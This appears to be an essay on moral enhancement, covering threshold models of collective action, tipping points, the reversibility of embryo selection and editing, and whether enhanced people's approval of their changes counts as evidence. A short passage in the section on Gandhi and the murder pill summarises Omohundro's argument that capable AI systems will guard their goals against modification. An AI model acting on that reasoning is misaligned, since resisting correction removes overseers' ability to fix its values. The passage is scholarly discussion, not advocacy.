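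Suppose 100 townspeople would each boycott slave-grown sugar once enough others had. The number of others each person needs is their threshold, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts the boycott alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins her, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 take part.

Suppose an enhancement makes the townspeople more alike by halving each person's distance from the average threshold of 49.5. The thresholds then run from 24.75 to 74.25. The average has not changed, and the most reluctant people have become easier to persuade. But nobody is willing to go first, so nobody joins.

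The boycott would now need 25 outsiders to start. The first townsperson would then join, bringing the total to 26, and two more would follow. The total would grow to 28, 32, 40, 56 and 88, and then everyone else would join.

A lower average could make up for the narrower spread. If the treatment also made people more willing to act, so that the average threshold fell to 24.75, the thresholds would run from 0 to 49.5 and everyone would join again.

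| Thresholds of the 100 people | Average | How many join without outside help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99, one person at each | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, but the person at 1 moves to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 24.75 to 74.25, evenly spaced | 49.5 | 0 |
| 0 to 49.5, evenly spaced | 24.75 | 100 |

The case in which one person's threshold moves from 1 to 2 comes from Granovetter, and it shows that such a chain can easily break even in a varied population. He also imagines drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About 37% of these crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% would contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half would therefore have at most one participant. A varied society can withstand these failures because people in other towns and other years can try again, but in the narrowed population no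 crowd would contain anyone willing to start.

More variation does not always help. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people in 100 join. Just above that point, nearly everyone does. As the spread grows further, participation falls towards 50 in 100, because a very varied population also contains many people who will hardly ever join.

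Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups of 100 whose members sometimes act too early or hold back too long, using Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds at its critical point. All of these groups reached nearly full participation with a little randomness, compared with only a quarter when members followed their thresholds exactly. So a few impulsive people can sometimes start a movement that lacks a committed instigator.

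But if the people in the narrowed sugar town were equally erratic, Macy and Evtushenko's formula implies that on average fewer than one of them would be boycotting at any moment, far short of the 25 needed. An enhancement that made people more self-controlled might also make them less erratic.

The same narrowing would block harmful movements. If the thresholds were for joining a lynch mob, the varied town would end up with 100 attackers and the narrowed town with none. The model therefore gives no general reason to want more variation.

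However, one kind of movement may find outside help more easily than the other. A government that wants a pogrom can send 25 of its own men to start it, and the narrowed town would then follow them as readily as it would follow 25 boycotters. The government's opponents would usually have more trouble bringing in outsiders, though they might find some abroad if other countries had not adopted the programme. Specker and colleagues report the philosopher John Shook's prediction that each country would wait for worse-behaved countries to go first.

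### How large a committed minority has to be

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a minority can overturn an established norm. Ten groups of 20 people could earn money by agreeing on a linguistic norm (Annenberg School for Communication, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*). Once a group had settled on one, people secretly working for the researchers pushed for a different one. Centola and colleagues varied these confederates' share of the group.

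Minorities consistently changed the norm once they reached a critical size of about 25%, but smaller ones failed to change it. *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, the researchers' account in Atlas of Science, compares this with the 51% that standard economic theory would require.

A narrower spread would make such a minority harder to find, which would hurt a reform that is just beginning. Suppose commitment to a reform follows a bell curve, and the most committed 25% of people would hold out for it as firmly as the confederates did. If a treatment halved everyone's distance from the average, only about 9% would still be that committed. The same treatment would help a reform that most people already support. If 60% had been committed enough beforehand, about 69% would be afterwards.

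The 25% figure may not carry over to moral reform. Participants lost nothing by giving up an arbitrary norm, and they earned money by agreeing with one another, whatever the norm was. A slaveholder who changed his mind about slavery, however, stood to lose a fortune. Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary with the setting.

### Fabiano on the fragility of moral traits

These calculations assume that the enhancer knows what the treatment does to each person. Fabiano (2020), in *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions*, doubts that anyone could predict what it would do to a society. He calls a trait fragile if changing it tends to produce results further from what people reasonably expected than changing other traits does. He also thinks a drug with a modest effect on each person carries this risk if a large share of humanity takes it, because it changes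 the normal range of human variation.

Fabiano argues about unexpected effects in general, including changes in spread. His best examples involve effects on groups that would be missed by studying one person at a time. For instance, a treatment might be designed to weaken people's preference for their own group so that they cooperate with everyone. Fabiano cites research suggesting that people who cooperate regardless of group are rare, and that those who care little about groups mostly look after themselves. Giving everyone the treatment might therefore make people who were loyal to their group selfish.

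Allen Buchanan has argued that evolution makes organisms robust. They often have more than one way to perform an important function, and damage to one part need not spread to the others. Fabiano replies that these protections evolved against recurring dangers, such as common mutations, and that our ancestors never faced moral enhancers. He adds that moral traits depend on many connected brain systems, so a change to one is more likely to affect others.

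Fabiano concludes that any substantial technological change to moral traits would probably do more harm than good. Unpredictability alone doesn't establish this, because unexpected effects can be good. His stronger argument is that damaging something takes less knowledge than improving it, so people will probably be able to alter moral traits before they know how to do so safely.

Uniform treatment would make such mistakes harder to detect. If half a country took a drug and cooperation between religious groups then declined only in that half, researchers would have good reason to suspect the drug. If everyone took it, researchers would have no untreated people for comparison and could easily blame the decline on the economy or the newspapers.

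### Whether growing diversity makes empathy more useful

Gyngell and Easteal reach a more favourable view of moral enhancement by starting from cognitive enhancement. They think people who can choose freely will enhance different abilities, and that some will enhance none. Some abilities also seem to trade off against each other. People who are good at shutting out distractions tend to do worse on tests of creativity, so one person might enhance concentration and another creativity.

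Such differences can help a group solve hard problems. A person working alone often stops at a solution that is good but not the best, because her way of thinking keeps her from seeing its faults. People who think alike tend to stop at the same solution. Like-minded slave owners, for example, might agree to feed and clothe their slaves better and consider the problem solved.

But people find it harder to cooperate and empathise with those who are very unlike them. Gyngell and Easteal therefore think that stronger empathy would become more useful as cognitive diversity grew. This is a good partial answer to the lock-in objection, because making people more alike in one respect could help them benefit from their other differences. Philadelphia's Quakers, for example, had a dissenter in Benjamin Lay, but few were willing to listen to him.

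The argument depends on some doubtful assumptions. Gyngell and Easteal admit that cognitive enhancement might reduce diversity, then assume for the sake of argument that it will not. They also rely on oxytocin, which has only a small effect on empathy. It is easier to tell whether a varied group has found a better design for an electricity network than whether it has found a better moral view. A person can also empathize with a dissenter without taking the dissenter's argument seriously.

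### Whether parents' choices would converge

A society could try to avoid uniformity by leaving enhancement to individuals and families. Specker and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Mark Walker, who would let parents decide which virtues to strengthen in their children but not let them choose vices.

In *Great minds think different*, Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) doubt that free choice would produce the best mix of traits. They value cognitive diversity partly because some norms are oppressive, and a population with some nonconformists is more likely to make social progress. They also think very different values can destroy trust, so they favour an optimum range of diversity. They see no reason to think nature has provided this optimum, since natural selection does not optimise for the good of society. But they offer no way to calculate it, and think it would be nearly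 impossible to achieve even if people could discover it.

The main example of convergence is extraversion. Extraverts tend to be happier and have better social relationships, so most parents who wanted the best for their child would probably choose it, even though society also benefits from having introverts. Parents might also converge on agreeableness, which is associated with empathy, trust and harmonious relationships. Few would choose a child as difficult as Lay. Parents acting for good reasons could therefore narrow moral variation without any government programme.

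Compassion raises the opposite problem. Anomaly and colleagues suppose that everyone would be better off in a very compassionate society, but an unusually selfish person there could profit from other people's trust. Each parent would then have a reason to choose a child slightly less compassionate than average, and if they all did so, the average would fall.

Parents do not all want the same things for their children. Sparrow notes that some cultures admire rugged individualism and material success, while others encourage compassion and generosity. If parents followed such ideals, the country might stay varied or become more so.

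That variation could still be of little use if it lay between communities rather than within them. Anomaly and colleagues report that political orientation is partly heritable, and that long-term partners resemble each other in politics more than in almost any other psychological trait. They think genetic selection might strengthen the genetic basis of existing political divisions. If each community enhanced its own favourite virtues, its members would become more alike and communities would grow further apart. People respond more to friends than to strangers, as Granovetter also notes, so a community without its own dissenters might not listen to dissenters from other communities. A national survey would not reveal this problem, because it would still show plenty of moral variation across the country.

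Anomaly and colleagues prefer a few simple rules to detailed control of parents' choices. One simple rule would limit the share of people in each community who may receive any one enhancement. It would preserve some variation and leave untreated people for comparison, but it would also rule out Persson and Savulescu's programme against terrorism.

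## Whether moral enhancements can be undone, and the case of germline change

Capping the share of people who may receive an enhancement limits how far a moral error can spread. How long the error lasts depends on whether anyone can undo the enhancement. A dose of methylphenidate wears off within a day, but a change to an embryo's genes lasts for the person's whole life, and her descendants can inherit it.

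### The means, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

| Means | How the treated person could undo it | What her children inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Stop taking it and wait hours or weeks | Nothing |
| Brain stimulation | Stop the sessions or switch off the implant, though removing electrodes takes an operation | Nothing |
| Childhood conditioning | Reflection, new surroundings or therapy, with uncertain success | No genetic change, but perhaps the same upbringing |
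| Surgery that destroys brain tissue | No known way | Nothing |
| Embryo selection | No earlier state to return to | A random half of her genes |
| Germline editing | No known way | One copy of each edit, if she has two |

Childhood conditioning is the hardest to classify, because no adult knows how she would have turned out without it. But ordinary upbringing seems to affect people less than most parents expect. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, report from twin and adoption research that growing up in the same household does not tend to make people more alike in personality. Anomaly and colleagues add that parents strongly influence their children's politics at first, but less so as the children grow up and choose their own surroundings. These findings come from ordinary homes, so they are a poor guide to what a state could do by conditioning every child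 with a stronger method.

Surgery can be more permanent for the patient. From the 1950s to the 1970s, surgeons in several countries tried to calm violent patients by destroying parts of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and anger. A patient who regretted the operation could not get the tissue back, but the damage could not be inherited by the patient's children.

It is unclear what undoing embryo selection would mean. If the parents had picked another embryo, they would have had a different child, so the child they did have has no earlier state to restore. Germline editing does change an existing embryo, but *You can't retract a designer baby* rejects the suggestion some people have made that doctors could simply edit again if something went wrong. The change would be in nearly all of the person's trillions of cells, and trying to reverse it could cause new problems.

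### Physical and political reversibility

An enhancement is physically reversible if some method would restore people's earlier dispositions. It is politically reversible if the people who control that method are able and willing to use it. Nordic sterilisation was permanent for most patients, but governments did stop sterilising people. A drug in the drinking water would be physically reversible but not politically reversible.

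Suppose a government adds a calming drug to the water, violence falls, and the government closes half its police stations. Twenty years later, researchers find that the drug makes people put up with unfair treatment. The drug would leave everyone's body within a week if the government stopped adding it, but the government might refuse to stop until it had rebuilt the police force. Citizens could not easily avoid the drug on their own, and Fabiano warns that people whose deeper desires had changed might not want to.

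Competition between countries could also make a programme hard to stop. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, model what might happen if doctors could edit many of an embryo's genes at once. They warn that countries might allow editing for traits unrelated to disease because they feared falling behind countries that already did. The same fear could discourage a country from stopping its programme if it later had doubts.

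### What reversibility is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on reversibility. Suppose an enhancement produces a gain of 1 unit in each generation if its moral target is right and a loss of 3 units if it is wrong. The chance that the target is wrong is 0.3, and we count the effects over ten generations. If the enhancement is permanent, its expected value is

$$0.7\times 10\times 1-0.3\times 10\times 3=-2.$$

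If people keep a correct enhancement but remove a mistaken one after a single generation, the expected value is

$$0.7\times 10\times 1-0.3\times 1\times 3=6.1.$$

The enhancement is equally likely to be a mistake whether the programme is permanent or its errors last a single generation. The permanent programme is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below 25%, while the other is worthwhile up to about 77%.

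The programme can have positive expected value even if a mistake takes several generations to remove. If the mistake lasts $n$ generations, the expected value is $7-0.9n$, which stays positive for up to seven generations. If people have the same chance of removing the mistake at the end of each generation, the programme needs a chance of about 6% to break even.

Physical reversibility is worth little to a society that can no longer recognise moral errors. If such a society tossed a coin after one generation to decide whether to keep the enhancement, it would discard half of its successes and keep half of its mistakes, for an expected value of −1.1.

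The example also suggests that an enhancer should accept a weaker treatment if it is easier to undo. A drug with half the effect in every generation, whether good or bad, would have an expected value of 3.05 if people removed mistakes after one generation, compared with −2 for the stronger permanent treatment. Different numbers would change the size of this advantage, and if the chance of error were only 5%, the stronger treatment would be better despite being permanent.

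### Lewis on the power of one generation over the next

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others. One of his examples is contraception, which gives people alive now power over who will exist later.

Every generation shapes the next, but the next normally changes what it inherits, which limits the power of earlier generations. Lewis imagines a generation that could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, even if they inherited better machines, because their ancestors would already have decided how those machines would be used. Lewis expected only a small group within the dominant generation, the "Conditioners", to hold this power.

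He also argues that the Conditioners could not choose good values for everyone else. They would treat traditional morality as one more thing to redesign, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them. This part of the argument does not apply well to Persson and Savulescu, since the moral traditions Lewis admired also praise altruism and justice. But even a programme that stayed entirely within traditional morality could still lock in that morality's errors.

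Lewis's claim about power between generations is harder to answer, at least if the first generation has made its descendants more deferential. If it had instead made them more sympathetic, they would still have its technology, would probably know better how to use it, and could revise its work.

### Habermas on consent

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a different argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). A girl whose parents raise her to be a musician can argue with them when she is older, reject their reasons and free herself from their expectations. If they had chosen her genes for the same purpose, they would have acted before she could reply, and she could not undo their choice by arguing with them later. Habermas fears that she might not see herself as the author of her own life or as the equal of the people who designed her.

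He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree. A defender of moral enhancement could say the same about kindness, since hardly anyone wishes they had been born crueller. But parents have to guess what their child would agree to. Most English parents in 1750 would have assumed that a daughter would be glad to be obedient by nature. If an edit had made her obedient, she might well have been glad of it, so her agreement would not have shown that they were right.

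Critics of Habermas point out that nobody consents to their genes, whether parents or chance determine them, and that a genetic tendency does not dictate what a person does. A woman born with a strong tendency towards sympathy can still ask whether it misleads her. Habermas can answer that her parents selected her genes with a plan for her, which is not true of genes inherited by chance. That difference matters for how she sees herself and her parents, but a disposition can be equally hard to revise whether it was planned or not.

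His contrast between genes and upbringing has some empirical support. According to Anomaly and colleagues, after people leave home, their parents' influence on their politics fades and the influence of their genes grows. Schwaba and colleagues found that people with genes associated with openness tended to move to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by midlife, which may make them more open still. But they also report that the heritability of personality traits in general falls with age, so genes do not always gain influence over time.

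Gene editing could avoid the problem of consent if doctors did it once people were old enough to decide for themselves. Visscher and colleagues discuss somatic editing, which changes cells in a person's body but not her eggs or sperm, so her children would not inherit the edits. People could wait for it if it became cheap and safe, but scientists do not know whether it could ever change traits that depend on very many genes and on tissue as hard to reach as the brain.

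### Editing again, and dilution by inheritance

Defenders of germline change argue that it need not be permanent, because later generations could edit again. An edited woman could not get her old genes back, but doctors might restore the earlier variants in her embryos if someone had kept a record of them. Thousands of variants affect personality, so doctors could also counteract a change to ten of them by changing others instead of restoring the originals.

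The other reply is that inheritance dilutes a change that few people carry. Suppose doctors edit both copies of ten places in an embryo's genome, so that the woman it becomes has 20 edited copies. If her partner has none of these variants, each of their children has 10 copies. If later partners have none either, the grandchildren have 5 on average, and the great-grandchildren 2.5. If every copy has the same effect, their combined effect on a descendant halves, on average, with each generation. The edits remain in the population but are spread more thinly among her descendants.

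A small programme would also barely change the population. In the model by Visscher and colleagues, if editing lowered one form of cholesterol by five standard deviations in 1% of people, the population's average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. Edited people could slow the dilution of their edits by having children mainly with one another. Schwaba and colleagues find that couples are only slightly alike in most personality traits, so this would probably not happen by itself, but it could if the edits were common in one religious or political community.

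None of this applies to a change that everybody receives. If all parents have 20 edited copies, all their children have 20 as well, because no parent has an unedited copy to pass on. New mutations would restore an old variant far too rarely to matter. To undo the change, doctors would have to edit the embryos of nearly every couple, and people already born would keep their edits.

Universal germline editing is hard to imagine at present. Editing embryos requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), so Visscher and colleagues expect most children to go on being conceived naturally. That makes a universal genetic error unlikely, but it also makes germline editing poorly suited to the near-universal programme that Persson and Savulescu need.

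### How well genes predict personality

Twin studies attribute about 30–60% of the differences in personality between people to genes. According to Schwaba and colleagues, the common genetic variants that researchers usually measure account for only about 10%. Each variant has a tiny effect, and a genetic score adds up these effects to predict a person's trait.

Parents who select an embryo are choosing between siblings, so a score is useful to them only if it predicts differences within a family. For some traits, scores partly reflect differences between families, such as where they live, and so predict less well between siblings. Schwaba and colleagues report that scores for the five main personality traits predict differences between siblings as strongly as differences between unrelated people.

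But the predictions are weak in both cases. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* tested scores on 4,532 people and found that they explained 3% of the variation in agreeableness and between 1% and 2% for each of the other four traits. Suppose a couple has ten embryos and picks the one with the highest score for agreeableness. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the scores of siblings have about half the variance of those of unrelated people. The child's expected gain is therefore about

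$$1.54\times\sqrt{0.03/2}\approx 0.19$$

standard deviations. This would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

If every couple did this for ten generations and the score stayed equally accurate, average agreeableness would rise by nearly two standard deviations. Each step would be small, so people would have many chances to stop or to select in the opposite direction. But stopping alone would not bring the average back down.

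The score might not stay accurate, though, especially for agreeableness. Schwaba and colleagues compared genetic effects on personality across regions, age groups and ways of measuring the traits. The average genetic correlation was 0.72 for agreeableness, compared with 0.90 for the other four traits. They suggest that cultures may judge the same behaviour differently. For instance, genes that make people sarcastic might count against agreeableness in one country but not in another. If parents selected genes for agreeableness, those genes might therefore not make their great-grandchildren agreeable by the standards of a later society.

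Genes that affect personality also affect many other traits. Schwaba and colleagues found that variants associated with openness, which Schaefer and Savulescu might hope to increase, were also associated with a higher risk of nearly all the psychiatric disorders they studied. Parents who selected for openness might not discover such a side effect until their children were adults.

### The debate over editing many genes

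Editing could produce much larger changes than selection if scientists knew which variants to edit. Visscher and colleagues calculate that changing ten variants could reduce a person's lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, and of schizophrenia from 1% to 0.1%. For major depression, ten edits would lower the risk only from 15% to 9%. They think that in about 30 years it may be possible to edit tens or hundreds of such variants, and they say the same techniques could alter personality. They warn that people with radically different psychologies "may develop very different values from those living today".

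These figures assume that the variants cause the diseases and are not just associated with them, which scientists have established for very few variants. In the model, ten correct edits make coronary artery disease about 32 times rarer among edited people, but only about 9.5 times rarer if the two most promising variants have no effect. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply in the same journal, argues that the technology carries considerable risk and that its benefits are uncertain.

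Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting edits to combinations of variants that already occur naturally. A similar rule for moral traits would keep people within the known range of human character. But it would not stop a programme from giving everyone the same character, or one that is admirable only by present moral standards.

### Embryo selection and editing in 2026

Clinics already sell embryo selection based on genetic scores. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) says parents use it to look for embryos that are "healthy" or "intelligent", and expects its use to grow even though the predictions are very uncertain. He wants professional bodies and governments to warn parents and to consider banning the practice. According to *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, the method is still experimental, and most of the data come from models, not from children.

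Nobody sells embryo editing, but laboratory work is advancing. Standard CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes and even the loss of a whole chromosome. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used base editing, a more precise method that changes a single letter of DNA. Scientists told Hunt that major obstacles remain before anyone could safely edit embryos for a pregnancy. Even safe embryo editing would not bring moral enhancement much closer, because correcting one letter that causes a disease is far simpler than changing a trait that depends on thousands of variants.

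Companies have become interested too. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics in New York, which tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos and hopes to prevent inherited diseases. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that participants at a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025 were also interested in engineering smarter, stronger and more resilient people. A method that could change resilience could probably also change traits more relevant to morality, such as compassion or obedience.

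Many countries still prohibit germline editing. Hunt counts 70, and NPR notes that making babies from edited embryos is illegal in the United States. Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* reports that in May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and other scientific organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, supports a temporary ban, and Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue for one of at least ten years. They cite the lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance.

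Bans of this kind may not last. Evans (2021) argues in *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* that the old moral line between somatic and germline editing has become ineffective and that nothing has replaced it. Better technology could also remove the safety objection, making a mass programme more feasible and increasing the danger of locking in a moral error. Ten years of research might show whether an edit hits the right gene, but moral errors can take much longer to recognise. The Nordic countries, for example, went on sterilising people for about four decades after passing their sterilisation laws.

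## Whether enhanced people would want to reverse their own enhancement

An easily reversible enhancement can still last a lifetime if the people who have it never want to reverse it. Suppose a woman takes a monthly injection that makes her more deferential. She could stop at any time, but her doctor always recommends another dose, and she is still deferential when she decides whether to take it. Her approval of the treatment is weak evidence that it improved her, because the treatment helped produce that approval.

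Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes the extreme case of a drug that causes people to make terrible decisions and feel glad they took it. Nobody who knew this beforehand would treat the future gladness as a reason to take the drug. Moral enhancement is a harder case because the enhanced person may be thinking clearly and know all the facts.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

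In a thought experiment popular on the web forum LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into a murderer. If he took it, he would not object to what he had become. But he decides by his current values, and he does not want people to die, so he refuses.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes a general argument of this kind about artificial intelligence in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argues that almost every sufficiently capable system will protect its goals from modification, because it chooses whatever action best serves its present goals. Changing those goals would affect everything it did afterwards, usually for the worse by its present standards. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. The agent would then work against what it used to care about, so it has good reason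 to guard against such persuasion beforehand.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent might drop part of a goal that takes up too much storage, or have an odd goal that refers to itself. It might also adopt a desire to take revenge even at a loss to itself, and let others know so that they would be afraid to harm it. The agent wants this new value because it serves the old ones. Someone who takes a drug to help her keep her resolutions has a similar motive.

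If the argument holds for moral enhancement, people will refuse treatments that conflict with their values, but anyone who receives one anyway, perhaps as a child, will then want to keep their new values.

However, most people are less single-minded than Omohundro's agents. A man may want to treat others fairly and also suspect that his idea of fairness is wrong, which gives him a reason to let others change it. An enhancement that left this suspicion intact could alter many of his other attitudes and still leave him willing to reconsider them. If it removed the suspicion, he would be more like Omohundro's agents.

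### How small steps add up

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) suggests that Gandhi might accept $1 million to take a weaker pill, one that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives. Alexander supposes that Gandhi would be comfortable going down to 95% of his original reluctance, but no further.

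After five pills, though, the man deciding about the sixth has only 95% of Gandhi's original reluctance. He is comfortable with 90%, so he takes five more. If this continues, he will have no reluctance left after a hundred pills. He will have approved of every pill when he took it, although the original Gandhi would not have agreed to take all hundred.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi should set a limit in advance, with a penalty for breaking it. For example, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask her to destroy them if he ever took a sixth pill. Gandhi will soon want to move the limit to 90%, but his friend could still hold him to the original one because her values do not change along with his.

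Parents could cause the same gradual change in a society without being paid. Suppose each generation chooses a treatment that makes its children slightly more obedient than itself. After five generations, people might be raising children whom their great-great-grandparents would have considered servile. Schaefer's "self-validating cycles" depend on enhancement changing people's attitude to enhancement, but here it only has to change how much obedience they consider normal. A constitution could set a maximum level of obedience, but the treated citizens could amend it. The limit would be safer if some of the people responsible for protecting it were untreated.

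A long series of small steps can also lead somewhere good. A society in which women vote and nobody may own another person would have appalled many English people of 1600. Their descendants reached it through many changes that seemed reasonable at the time. Gandhi's slope is alarming because we know murder is wrong. We therefore cannot conclude that later generations went wrong just because the first would have rejected the result.

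### Recruits and vampires

In another of Harman's examples, a person is deciding whether to join the army reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority, but she expects that service would make her more respectful of it and that she would come to value the change. Harman argues that this expectation is a poor reason to join. People can reasonably prefer the character they have, even when a different one would have been better. The recruit's gladness would therefore be reasonable without showing that she had made the best choice, and she would probably also be glad if she had stayed a civilian.

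The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied choices of this kind as transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. Paul (2019) explains that a human cannot know beforehand what it is like to be one. The vampires all recommend it, but their preferences are now those of vampires. Bloom's *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019) quotes Paul's case of a vegetarian neighbour, a practising Buddhist, who was delighted with her new life even though a vampire had bitten her against her will.

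Bloom writes his reply as a conversation with a vampire, who points out that people's preferences change all the time. Hardly anyone would refuse a jazz appreciation course just because they do not like jazz yet. Bloom's human narrator accepts much of this but thinks moral views are different. If he believes it is wrong to treat people as food, he should not want to lose that belief.

This is a good reason to refuse the murder pill, but it is too strong as a general rule. A slaveholder who thought slavery was right could use it to avoid every book that might change his mind. Someone who admits she may be wrong can instead avoid only things that would change her moral view whether or not that view was mistaken. This narrower rule excludes the vampire's bite and the deference injection but allows arguments and new evidence.

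Other people's testimony can still help. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman could rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on others' testimony about the value of parenthood, even if she could not imagine it herself. Testimony about a moral enhancement would be most useful when outsiders could check part of it. An untreated colleague learns very little if a treated employer reports only that he now feels like a better man, but if he reports that his staff used to be afraid of him, she can ask them.

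### Adaptive preferences and the history of a value

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells the story of an old clown of the Fratellini family who said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the son's approval does nothing to justify what the father did.

She explains why with Jon Elster's idea of an adaptive preference, one that a person forms unconsciously in response to having fewer options. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The clown's injury ruled out many other lives for him, so his contentment may just have been his way of coping. People with a permanent enhancement are in a similar position, because they cannot go back and would gain nothing from regret.

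A reversible treatment removes this reason for doubt, since a person who could stop and chooses not to is probably not just resigned to it. But her approval may still be unreliable, because the deference injection changes what she thinks of her options without taking any away, so she has no loss to cope with.

Some accounts of autonomy deal with this by looking at how a person acquired a value. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), imagines two equally hard-working philosophers. Ann became hard-working through her own choices. Beth preferred a more relaxed life until her dean had her brainwashed overnight to share Ann's values. Both now fully endorse their values, but Mele thinks only Ann holds them autonomously. John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposes roughly that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the way it developed if she had paid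 attention to it with her ability to reflect intact.

These accounts explain what is wrong with enhancing people secretly or by force, but they are less useful against lock-in, because a value can be a person's own and still be mistaken. A woman who chose to become more deferential after careful thought might meet Christman's condition and then never question authority again. Beth could still decide next year that she works too hard, if the brainwashing left her able to reflect.

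### What would make approval count

People's approval of a change is evidence that it is good only if they would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose we start 70% confident that an enhancement is a moral improvement. If enhanced people approve of 95% of good changes and 90% of bad ones, their approval should raise our confidence only to 71%. If another group of judges approves of 80% of good changes and 30% of bad ones, their approval should raise it to 86%.

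Regret would be stronger evidence than approval. On the same figures, treated people disapprove of 5% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, so their disapproval should lower our confidence that a change was good from 70% to 54%. Researchers should therefore take it seriously if even a few people come to regret a treatment that makes most people content.

One safeguard that could make approval more informative is to ask for consent before the treatment. This prevents the dean from brainwashing Beth, but it does not prevent shared errors, since many English wives in 1750 might have agreed to a treatment for disobedience.

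A trial period would be a better test. A woman could take a drug for six months, stop for six months, and say at the end of each period what she thinks of the drug. Her family and colleagues could record how she behaved in both. If she approved of the drug only while she was taking it, the drug probably caused the approval. If she still approved after it had worn off, the evidence would be stronger, though she might have forgotten how some things looked to her while she was taking it. The method works only for treatments that wear off completely.

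Where no trial is possible, Howard recommends comparing both futures. She thinks a parent's decision is justified if the child would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Being glad is not enough, because people are often glad whichever way things went. Treating a boy prone to violent rages might pass this test, since many violent men wish somebody had helped them earlier. Making a girl obedient would probably fail it, because she would also have been glad if her parents had left her alone.

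The test can still give the wrong result when people on both sides of a change share an error. In Britain in 1955, a man attracted to other men faced prison and contempt. He might well have been glad to have an effective conversion treatment and regretted not having one. Howard can reply that the man's regret would have come from unjust conditions that society could change, and that parents should not treat such conditions as fixed. That is right, but a parent in 1955 would have had to recognise the injustice to apply the test correctly.

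Another possible safeguard is to have unenhanced people judge the enhancement. The treatment has not influenced their approval, but they judge by the old values, which may be mistaken. If a treatment made some citizens of a slave port more sensitive to suffering, their untreated neighbours might conclude that it had made them sentimental and bad for trade. Disagreement between treated and untreated people should therefore prompt investigation rather than settle the question. It would help to include people from other societies in that investigation, since they may not share either group's assumptions.

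### The comparison with moral education

Defenders of enhancement can object that the same is true of upbringing. Parents who teach a child to value honesty usually produce an adult who is glad they did, and few people think the adult's approval makes the lessons suspect. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017) quotes the remark that moral enhancement is in one sense "nothing new at all".

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used children's later approval to justify parental authority. Howard reports that he described parents' restrictions as a wager that their children will one day agree the restrictions were wise. John Rawls was more sceptical of later approval. He thought that if a psychiatrist's treatment made a patient abandon one philosophical belief for another, the patient's later acceptance would be irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified.

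Howard thinks Rawls goes too far, because every value has a cause and nobody chooses their first values. She thinks it matters how the treatment leads the patient to accept it. If it simply implants the acceptance, the psychiatrist is justifying the treatment by approval that the treatment itself will cause. If the patient has instead developed views over time that she can defend with independent reasons, her approval carries some weight.

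The comparison with ordinary upbringing is a good answer to anyone who would reject an enhancement merely because it shapes people's later judgement. But the two can differ in degree. Upbringing fails often enough that a grown child's approval is some evidence in its favour, whereas approval of a treatment that almost nobody ever regretted would be weaker evidence. A school that punished every question would be open to the same criticism as the deference injection.

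### Noticing an error over ten generations

The earlier ten-generation example, with its 30% chance of a moral mistake, shows how much depends on this. Suppose now that people can remove a mistaken enhancement whenever they want to, but that in each generation they have only a chance $d$ of noticing the mistake. If they remove it at the end of the generation in which they notice, and the gains and losses are the same as before, the expected value is

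$$7-0.9\times\frac{1-(1-d)^{10}}{d}.$$

The fraction is the average number of generations that a mistake lasts.

| Chance of noticing in each generation | Average duration of a mistake, in generations | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | +3.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | −0.2 |
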